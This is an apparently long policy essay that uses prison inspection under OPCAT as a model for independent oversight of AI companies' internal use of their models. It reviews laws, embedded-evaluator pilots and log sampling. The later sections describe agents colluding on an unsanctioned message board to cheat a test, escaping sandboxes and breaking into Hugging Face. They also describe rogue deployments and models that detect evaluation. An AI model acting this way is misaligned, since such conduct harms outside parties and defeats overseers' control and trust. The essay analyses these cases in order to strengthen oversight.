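# Prison and psychiatric inspection as a model for overseeing how AI companies use their own models

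## What are preventive visiting bodies, and why compare an AI company to a closed institution?

A preventive visiting body is an independent organization that regularly visits prisons, police cells, locked psychiatric wards and similar places to find and reduce the risk of abuse, without waiting for a complaint. These places are closed institutions, which people cannot freely enter or leave. Ninety-six states have agreed by treaty to admit such visitors, and most of Europe had a regional system before that treaty existed.

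The companies that build the most capable AI models pose a problem that looks similar, at least from the outside. They use new models internally weeks or months before the public can try them, and outsiders see very little of that use. Some companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access resembling an employee's, but the practice is very new. Prison visitors have done a version of this job for decades and have written a good deal about how to do it.

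### Looking before anything has gone wrong

The idea of a worldwide visiting system came from Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Swiss banker. In the 1970s he studied ways of fighting torture and concluded that the Red Cross's visits to prisoners of war and political prisoners worked extremely well. He wanted the same visits for every place of detention, and in 1977 he founded the Swiss Committee against Torture to campaign for them. The committee later became the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which told this history in a manual it wrote with the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights (IIHR).

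APT and IIHR's *Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture* (2010) also explains the reasoning behind preventive visits. Detainees depend on staff for their most basic needs. Abuse can come from a deliberate policy of repression, but it can just as well come from negligence, thin budgets, poor training or weak supervision, and it can continue unchallenged when nobody from outside is looking. Visits should deter abuse because staff know that an outsider may walk in. Visitors also see the conditions for themselves instead of relying on an official's account, so they can make practical recommendations. The manual bases its claim about deterrence on the experience of the Red Cross and of European visitors, which is testimony from practitioners rather than a measurement.

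Preventive visiting differs from other kinds of oversight in what it asks and when. Suppose a prisoner reports that two officers beat him in a segregation unit. A complaints body decides whether his complaint is justified. The police investigate whether the officers committed a crime, which a prosecutor must then prove against named people. If a private firm runs the prison, the authority that licenses or contracts it asks whether the firm still meets its conditions. A preventive visiting body could have asked, a year before the beating, how often staff in that unit used force, whether anyone senior read the forms they filled in afterwards, whether cameras covered the corridor, and whether a prisoner could see a doctor without asking the same staff for permission.

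The visitors make recommendations and do not assign individual guilt. *Preventing Torture* (2018), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), says that national visiting bodies look for patterns and systemic risks. They leave it to others to investigate or rule on cases of ill-treatment, even those they come across during a visit.

### Two levels of visitors

Gautier's idea became law in the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, or OPCAT. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2002 by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions, and it came into force in June 2006. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against it. The parent convention already had a Committee against Torture, which reads states' reports and hears complaints. But that committee can visit a country only on well-founded allegations that torture is systematic there, and only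 with the state's consent. A state that ratifies OPCAT consents once, in advance, to visits that require no allegation.

The first four articles of the UN General Assembly's *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) lay out the structure:

- Article 1 sets the objective, a system of regular visits by independent international and national bodies.
- Article 2 creates the international body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT), and commits it to confidentiality, impartiality, non-selectivity, universality and objectivity.
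- Article 3 obliges each state to set up, designate or maintain one or several visiting bodies of its own, its national preventive mechanism (NPM).
- Article 4 obliges the state to let both levels into any place under its jurisdiction and control that holds, or may hold, people who cannot leave at will, whether a public authority ordered the detention, prompted it, consented to it or merely let it happen.

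The phrase "may hold" extends Article 4 of OPCAT to places that visitors only suspect of holding people. The article also covers private custodial settings, so visitors have the same access to a prison run for profit as to one run by the state. It does not cover an AI company's offices, because employees are free to leave, so OPCAT can serve only as a template for overseeing the company.

Both levels visit places of detention and make recommendations. The SPT also advises states on setting up their NPMs and offers those bodies training, while the NPMs can comment on draft laws. Negotiators spent most of the 1990s trying to agree on a purely international body. They remained stuck until 2001, when Mexico, backed by other Latin American states, proposed requiring each country to create a national body as well.

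That proposal broke a diplomatic deadlock, and it also made up for how few countries the SPT can visit each year. The SPT planned eight country visits for 2025, but the UN's cash crisis cut them to four, to Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). On those four trips its members entered more than 100 places of detention and interviewed more than 900 people. APT's *Base de datos OPCAT*, a database on the treaty, lists 96 states parties, so at four countries a year the SPT would need 24 years to visit them all. Any regular visiting has to come from the NPMs, of which the database counts 79.

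A third visiting body, the Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), operates in Europe. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, created it through a convention adopted in 1987, while the UN draft based on the same idea was still pending. The CPT visits places of detention in the member states that have ratified the convention, and it draws on the work of domestic bodies where they exist. The Council of Europe reported that on one trip to the United Kingdom, the delegation consulted the national prison inspectorate, the health care regulator and senior officials, and gave the government preliminary observations before it left.

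### England's inspectors and volunteers

The UK shows how untidy the national level can be in practice. It ratified OPCAT in 2003 and designated its NPM in 2009. According to the UK National Preventive Mechanism's *Factsheet* (2026), the NPM consists of 21 separate organisations, which divide the work by nation and by type of institution. Some send volunteers often to see daily life, while others send professionals less often to examine systems and processes in detail.

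HM Inspectorate of Prisons is the main professional body. Its inspectors judge a prison against four tests: whether prisoners are safe, whether staff treat them with respect, whether they have purposeful activity, and whether the prison prepares them for release. The inspectorate sets its own criteria, drawing on international human rights standards. An inspection normally takes two weeks, most inspections are unannounced, and the prison cannot refuse entry, according to Criminal Justice Joint Inspection's *HM Inspectorate of Prisons for England and Wales*. In the year to March 2026 the inspectorate published 84 reports, including reports on full inspections of 40 adult prisons. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) states that inspectors can show where a prison has to improve but cannot force it to.

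Ministers appoint the volunteers to Independent Monitoring Boards, one for each prison and immigration detention facility. The Independent Monitoring Boards' *National Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 1,030 members on 133 boards, who made 37,870 visits in 2025, or about 285 per board and more than five a week. The boards reported on 109 adult prisons that year, so the inspectorate's 40 full inspections imply that a given prison gets one roughly every three years, with the volunteers visiting in between.

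One of the boards' findings shows how the preventive approach works. Prison staff are supposed to regularly observe prisoners at risk of suicide or self-harm. At Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London, a check of camera footage from one week in May 2025 suggested that staff had made only half of these observations thoroughly and on time. No single prisoner could have known this, so a complaint would not have revealed it.

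The other finding came from Low Newton, a women's prison. Women were arriving there after many hours in the same van as men, some after verbal abuse, and one had soiled herself because nobody had given her adequate toileting equipment. The board wrote to the deputy head of the prisoner escort service, whose reply dealt mainly with whether the transport suppliers had met their contractual performance indicators. A contract manager and a visitor can notice different things about the same journey, and an AI company that checks its internal use only against its own written policy could respond to concerns in a similar way.

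The visiting body for psychiatric wards in England is the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the country's regulator of health and social care. It has a legal duty to monitor how hospitals use their powers under the Mental Health Act, and its reviewers visit and interview detained patients. They made 823 monitoring visits in 2023/24, according to CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24*. The next year they made 635, according to *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25*, a summary by the regional health body South West London ICS.

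The CQC does more than make preventive visits. According to its *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* (2026), it also reviews complaints (it received 2,552 under the Act that year), provides doctors to give second opinions, and requires hospitals to act on its concerns. The distinction between preventive visits and other oversight is therefore between tasks, and a single organisation can do several of them. The English arrangement may soon change, because the Ministry of Justice has announced plans to merge the monitoring boards with the prison inspectorate and the Lay Observers, who monitor court custody.

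### What happens to a model before its release

Internal deployment is an AI company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the company ever releases it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, did much to popularise the term. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it slightly more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The broader meaning is more useful here because staff can keep using a model after its release, possibly in a version with fewer restrictions than customers get.

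The models are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable of their time, and companies never release some of the versions they use internally. One kind is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Companies use these models in research but don't offer them to customers. In principle, a company can use a model internally at any stage of its safety training. Stix and colleagues expect some pressure to apply weaker safeguards to internal use than to public use, since safeguards often reduce capability.

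Privileges may differ even more. A customer's model can access what the customer connects it to. An internal model might read the company's source code and unpublished research, write the code that trains its successor, and run that code on the company's computing clusters without a person approving each step. In the extreme case, it could have permission to alter its own training or the mechanisms that oversee it. Stix and colleagues called this conjecture because, when they wrote, there was no public evidence about which permissions companies granted.

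A company could give the whole staff, chosen teams or a few leaders access to the model, and other AI systems may use it too. Narrow access lowers the risk of misuse, but it also leaves fewer people who know what the model can do. The model's work ranges from answering an employee's questions, through taking over part of a project, to acting as a virtual colleague that makes its own decisions and may replace a team. Stix and colleagues worry most about using models for AI research, because each model helps to build the next and people may check less and less of the result.

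The length of internal use before release varies considerably. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months, and its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber-offence capabilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. A few known cases cannot establish a trend. Some models may also never be released. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to make superintelligence its only product, would presumably keep every earlier model to itself.

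While a model is used only inside the company, most of the usual warning signs are missing. When a public chatbot misbehaves, users post screenshots, academics try to reproduce the fault, rivals run comparisons and customers cancel. Companies also usually publish some account of a model's abilities when they release it. An internal model has no customers, and no outside testers unless the company invites them. If it makes a damaging change to a training system, the evidence is in an agent log, a company-owned record of the AI agent's instructions, its actions and the systems it touched.

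Stix and colleagues point out that companies also have less commercial reason to make internally used models safe, because they make products safe partly to protect their reputation and please buyers. They also expect companies to learn what a model can do largely by using it, so a safety problem may first appear as a failure during someone's work. Rules in California, New York and the EU have since begun to require reports on the risks of internal use. These reports should give outsiders more information, but the companies write them themselves, and Maheshwari and colleagues still describe outside visibility as limited.

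### The likeness

A prison and an AI company both decide who may enter and keep most of the evidence about their own conduct, which can make it hard for outsiders to see how they normally operate. In 2025 the Independent Monitoring Boards in England reported enormous efforts to repair prisons before inspections, and young offender institutions that temporarily opened disused areas when senior leaders visited. In one prison they found alarming under-reporting of the use of PAVA, an incapacitant spray. Boards also had trouble getting data, and in immigration detention this sometimes included data they had a right to see. An AI company holds its logs, test results and incident records, and chooses which to show unless the law requires disclosure.

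In both settings, the people who know most about the institution depend on it. A prisoner who talks to an inspector then goes back to the same wing and the same officers. An AI company's employee is far freer, but relies on the company for a salary and often for shares, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

Harm can also surface late. In a prison, small departures from the rules may become routine long before somebody dies. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI system helps write the code for later models while covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The damage might appear only several models later, when it would be hard to trace and harder to undo. This scenario is hypothetical, whereas the prison examples are documented.

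Some institutions are closed, hold the evidence about themselves, have power over the people who know most, and can do harm that surfaces late. The hypothesis is that regular visits by independent outsiders to such institutions will find risks that complaints, product testing and the institutions' own reports miss. Comparing AI companies to prisons does not imply that they mistreat anyone, and the comparison may fail because the two differ so plainly.

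## Who can inspect an AI company's internal use of models today?

Few outsiders have anything like a prison inspector's right to enter an AI company. US state officials get summaries of companies' conclusions about their own internal use of models. EU officials can demand documents and test some models. The outsiders who now work in the companies' offices are there by invitation.

### Reports to state officials

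California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that December, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The main duties in both laws fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

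Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the two statutes with EU law and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found that California and New York treat internal use almost identically. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight;
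- review those assessments when it decides to release a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally";
- send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every quarter;
- report critical safety incidents, and note whether internal use was involved.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also requires developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, so the state knows which developers it is supervising. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects some employees who report risks.

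Officials receive all of this as written summaries, without the test results, the methods or the raw incident logs. Kwon and Casper found nothing in either statute that would let officials check whether a summary is accurate. A prison inspectorate would be in roughly the same position if every governor sent it a quarterly letter about the use of force but it could never ask for the underlying forms.

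*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law more favourably than Kwon and Casper do. It says the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. But it also says California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Kwon and Casper were reading the statute's text, which relies on companies much more than it provides for verifying their claims. This imbalance matters beyond California because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

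### Europe's powers, and models that never go on sale

The EU has stronger tools. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents and information from any company that provides a general-purpose AI model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a risk on the scale of the whole EU market. It can get access for this through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both powers apply from August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Neither article provides for a visit to the company's offices.

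It is less clear whether the powers cover a model that the company never releases. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report disclosed that an internal-only research model played the broadest confirmed role. After the break-in, Andrš (2026) considered internal-only models in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and concluded that they may well fall under the Act.

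Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act would cover most internal models in operational use. The Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the market and AI systems that it puts into service, which includes supplying a system for its own use. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when the company that developed it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that staff have connected to the company's codebase, tools and computing cluster is plausibly such a system.

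The recital also exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, should always meet the relevant obligations. Another exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that it would protect a company using a model to speed up its commercial research. Their reading seems sound, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding, and as of January 2026 nobody had tested these boundaries. The reasoning also concerns systems put into service in the EU, so a model used only by staff in San Francisco would be a harder case.

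Even where the Act applies, the AI Office would by default learn little about an internal model. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when the company places the model on the market. If the company keeps the model in-house, the office would mainly receive the company's high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The office could request more information, but only if it knew that information existed.

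### What these laws would miss

Neither state law defines "extensively", whether by number of users, length of use or how far the company relies on the results. One company might let fifty researchers try out a model for a week, and another might have it write most of the training code for three months. Each would decide for itself whether the review was due. The computing threshold is also weak. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a commentary on US testing policy, De Mooy (2026) points out that more efficient algorithms erode such thresholds, and that further training can change what a model can do while using too little computing power to cross one.

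Disclosures can also lag behind changes to a model. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day through February while connecting it to new tools and workflows. By March it may be substantially more capable, but because no single change met the company's own criteria for a new disclosure, outsiders might not learn of this until the next quarterly summary. The European code handles this better because it ties reassessment to events such as access to additional tools or an increase in the computing power a model uses when it runs. But the company still judges whether a change was material. Prisons also change between inspections, though rarely this fast.

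The most basic problem is that officials may not know what to inspect, whereas a prison inspectorate knows where the prisons are. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not affect a model used only inside the company. The department would also have to know which developer to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because regulators need the information to establish jurisdiction but can compel it only once they have jurisdiction. New York's register partly solves the problem by identifying the developers, but it does not identify the models they run.

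### Government testing by agreement

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which AI companies give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. When De Mooy wrote in early August, the framework was due that week, and the White House had announced that it would keep the framework secret. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

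Participation is voluntary. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and De Mooy notes that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models. Companies may still find it hard to refuse. In the eight weeks after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks. De Mooy guesses that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them.

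The 30-day window is poorly suited to internal use because it counts back from a release. With GPT-4, such a window would have opened only about five months into OpenAI's internal use, and a model that a company never intends to release has no date to count from. The unpublished framework may contain more than the order does, but officials who test a model learn what it can do, not which permissions staff have given it or who checks its work.

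### How outside evaluators got in

In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents the companies used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers February 16 to March 16. METR organised the evidence around whether agents had the means and motive to cause harm, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity.

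METR was mainly concerned with "rogue deployments", in which a set of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust over the following months.

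METR assessed companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of releases. This makes it more like an inspection programme than a product test. METR tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026.

The terms of participation were much weaker than an inspectorate's. Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information in the report, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

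On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing down AI development. He gave as reasons the Hugging Face break-in and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. His precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment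 teams.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

On September 29 both companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. The Accord vaguely mentions future laws or regulations, and Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

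On September 30, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, welcomed the pledges but warned that the results "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The announcement sets no end date for this access. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in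 October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models subvert the methods meant to align or control them. This includes whether training encourages it and whether it happens during internal deployment.
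- METR intends to make two assessments. One covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The other, on OpenAI's monitoring, had only preliminary agreement.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses internally to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives no team size, but mentions a fuller assessment intended for early 2027.
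- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will embed researchers to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible partners, but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and had not mentioned the pledge.

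In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes". Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, along with two other employees who worked on safety. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

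The critics are right about the gap between the pledge and the agreements. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots still have some use, since an assessor with a fixed assignment can answer the question it was given, and the question about subversion during internal use is a good one. But prison inspectors are also supposed to notice things nobody thought to list, and an assignment this specific gives an assessor less chance to do that.

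### What a company could end tomorrow

Under Article 33 of OPCAT, a state's withdrawal from the prison visiting system takes effect one year after it notifies the UN. Only the state can withdraw, and prison governors have no say in the decision. An AI company, by contrast, decides whether to admit the embedded evaluators who assess it.

No company can opt out of SB 53 or the EU AI Act, but it has some room to keep a particular model outside them by deciding that its internal use of the model is not yet extensive. It may also be able to avoid New York's RAISE Act by keeping a model out of the state, since Kwon and Casper note that the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly there. The duties a company cannot avoid mostly require it to send reports.

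A company could legally stop cooperating with the federal testing programme at any time, but it would then have to deal with export controls and White House displeasure. The Accord has only the legal force its signatories choose to give it.

Anthropic could end METR's access about as quickly as it can lock out a departing employee, since the team depends on the company's equipment and office space. No law would prevent this, though it would break a prominent public promise, which would be embarrassing and might lead some staff to leave. OpenAI could let its pilots lapse. Transluce's six weeks will be over by about mid-January, and OpenAI could choose not to arrange the next round, which would be less noticeable than cancelling a pilot.

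In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for federal legislation, one of which is embedded evaluators. He calls Anthropic's own measures voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. If Congress passed such a law, the legislature rather than the company would decide who may enter, as is already the case for prisons.

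## What may visitors see, and what would equal access to an AI company be?

Visitors to a prison can learn only as much as their access to its rooms and records allows. OPCAT requires states to grant this access rather than leaving it to the prison governor. Article 14 lists what a state must give the SPT, and Article 20 does the same for the NPMs. Both lists would need some adapting before they could apply to an AI company, because much of what matters there is software rather than rooms.

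### What OPCAT obliges a state to show

In the UN General Assembly's text, the two lists are nearly identical. Visitors have a right to:

- all information on how many people the state is detaining, how many places it uses and where those places are;
- all information on the detainees' treatment and conditions;
- every place of detention, including its "installations and facilities";
- private interviews with detainees and with anyone else who may have relevant information;
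- a free choice of which places to visit and whom to interview.

These rights depend on each other. Visitors need a complete list of places to choose sensibly between them, and the list is of little use if the state decides which ones they see. Similarly, access to "installations and facilities" means that a prison governor can't limit visitors to a newly repainted wing and keep them out of the punishment cells.

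Article 14 describes the SPT's access as "unrestricted", a word that Article 20 omits for the NPMs. The difference looks important but may not be, because only Article 14 has a clause on when a state may object to a visit. The treaty therefore lists no ground on which a state may keep its own national body out of a prison.

A state can object to an SPT visit only if it has an urgent and compelling reason that temporarily prevents the visit. The reason must be national defence, public safety, a natural disaster or serious disorder in the place to be visited. Commercial secrecy is not a permitted reason, and a declared state of emergency is not enough. The clause covers only entry to a particular place, so a riot in one prison does not excuse the state from handing over that prison's records or opening another prison. An objection can only postpone a visit, because once the riot is over the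 state no longer has a ground for objecting.

### When a state refuses anyway

The SPT cannot force entry. If a state won't cooperate, the SPT can ask its parent body, the Committee against Torture, to make a public statement or publish the SPT's report. The committee decides by majority vote after hearing from the state. The SPT can also stop the visit and announce why.

The SPT suspended its visit to Australia on October 23, 2022, about a week after arriving. New South Wales had refused to let the delegation into its places of detention, and Queensland had kept it out of inpatient mental health units. The SPT also said it had not received all the documents it asked for. The federal government had ratified OPCAT and was cooperating, but the states run the prisons, and neither New South Wales nor Queensland changed its position. The SPT terminated the visit in February 2023.

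A suspended visit to Ukraine ended better. The SPT broke off the visit in May 2016 after the authorities denied it access to places in several parts of the country where it suspected the security service was holding people. It returned that September and completed the visit. OPCAT covers places where people "are or may be deprived of their liberty", and the words "may be" fit this case because the visitors had a suspicion but no official list to confirm it.

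The main consequence of refusing in both countries was publicity, which Ukraine evidently wanted to avoid but New South Wales and Queensland tolerated. Australia's case also shows that a promise of access from an AI company's leaders would mean little unless it bound the people who control access. A chief executive can pledge full access, and an individual research team can still decline to add an outsider to its systems.

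### The same rights inside an AI company

No treaty or statute lists what an evaluator should see at an AI company. A fairly literal translation of OPCAT's list would look like this:

| What OPCAT visitors may see or choose | Counterpart at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Number of detainees; number and location of places | An inventory of every model in internal use, including versions the company will never release, with where each runs and who or what uses it |
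| Information on treatment | Agent logs, monitoring alerts and incident records |
| Information on conditions | The permissions each model has, and the safeguards on its use |
| All places, with their installations and facilities | Checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different points in training), training runs, test environments and internal discussion channels |
| Choice of places and people | Choice of models, dates, logs and staff |

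The inventory is probably the most important item. A prison can count its prisoners at roll call, but an AI company may have hundreds of checkpoints and specially trained variants, and has to decide which of them count as being in use. A workable rule might be to list any version that staff or other AI systems run for their work, however briefly. Without such a list, evaluators can examine everything the company shows them and still not know that another model exists.

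Evaluators next need to see a model's permissions, which determine how much harm it could do. A log shows that an agent edited a file, but not whether it could have edited the monitoring code. Discussion channels are also useful because staff are likely to mention odd behaviour to each other well before anyone opens an incident record, much as officers in an English prison write in the wing observation book.

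A company could give evaluators equal access without handing over its models. An evaluator can run a checkpoint on the company's own machines without being able to copy it, just as a prison inspector can look into every cell without keeping the keys. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues for working on site partly because it allows deeper and more flexible assessment while keeping the material under stronger security controls. For the most sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the team could read it on site under a restrictive confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise what the company can't share directly.

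### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of which kinds of access matter, because outsiders have since established much of what happened and when. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises the findings. Around 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in its own sandbox (a computing environment meant to be isolated), collaborated on an unsanctioned message board to cheat on a test. About 700 of them took part in the break-in to try to get the answers.

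The warning signs began some six weeks earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On June 27, after an automated security flag, another team found activity linked to the test and the board.
- On July 5, an outage on the board triggered a security incident.
- On July 11, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- About a week after that, OpenAI worked out what was going on.

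Sabin (2026) likewise reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report dates the first signs to training runs in May. The behaviour therefore arose while the company was still training and testing the model, well before outsiders usually get involved.

It also arose mostly in a model that OpenAI did not intend to release to outsiders. According to Jackson and Ford, 95% of the agents ran on this "highly-persistent internal model", which OpenAI has since deactivated and quarantined. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the episode as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

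Until recently, external evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident. The timing alone seems enough to show this, because a model with no planned release has no final checkpoint to send out, and the break-in would have been over by the time any related model was ready for customers.

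Even if OpenAI had sent the right model to an outside tester in June, the tester would probably have missed most of what went wrong. The agents' conduct depended on hundreds of them sharing a place to post, and on a test environment they could escape. The company's part in the failure, seeing the signs and not connecting them, is not a property of the model. Apollo Research argues more generally that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It adds that models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, which makes their behaviour in a formal test less informative.

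The remaining 5% of agents are a partial exception because they ran on other models. Testing one of those models might have revealed some willingness to cheat, but it would not have revealed a message board.

The alerts and internal reports contained the evidence that could have exposed the problem in time. An evaluator with a standing right to read them could have asked about the June 27 flag two weeks before the break-in. But access might not have been enough, since OpenAI's own teams had that evidence and did not connect it. An outsider reading alerts from the whole company might have been better able to connect what two separate teams had seen, or might have been overwhelmed by the number of alerts.

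### Who picks the sample

OpenAI brought in three outside investigators after the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The access they had affected their conclusions. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the first sighting in late May. Jackson and Ford add that the investigators had no access to the unreleased model.

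The three investigators had more material than they could read in their six days on site. They had well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. Just to read the message board, each would have had to get through more than 55,000 entries a day. They relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to do the reading, and that model had been involved in the activity. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

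The composition of the dataset mattered more than its size. According to METR (2026), OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators questioned how the company had constructed the datasets, and OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for August 15 and 16 with a more comprehensive set of transcripts. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened and what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" on that last visit.

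Nothing here suggests OpenAI was hiding the missing transcripts. The investigators said they appreciated its willingness to share more, and that the broader data greatly strengthened the report. But this makes the case more worrying as a guide to ordinary oversight, because even a cooperative company under intense public scrutiny first supplied a dataset that gave investigators a substantially different picture.

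Suppose a company's agents produce a million logs in a month, and 1,000 of them show an agent trying to get around its monitoring. If an evaluator draws 3,000 logs at random from the full million, the chance of missing all 1,000 is about 5% (0.999^3,000). Now suppose the company hands over 900,000 logs but leaves out one research group's computing cluster, where all 1,000 attempts took place. The evaluator could read all 900,000, which is 300 times as many, and find nothing. The company may not know it has left out anything interesting, because the group might simply store its logs somewhere else.

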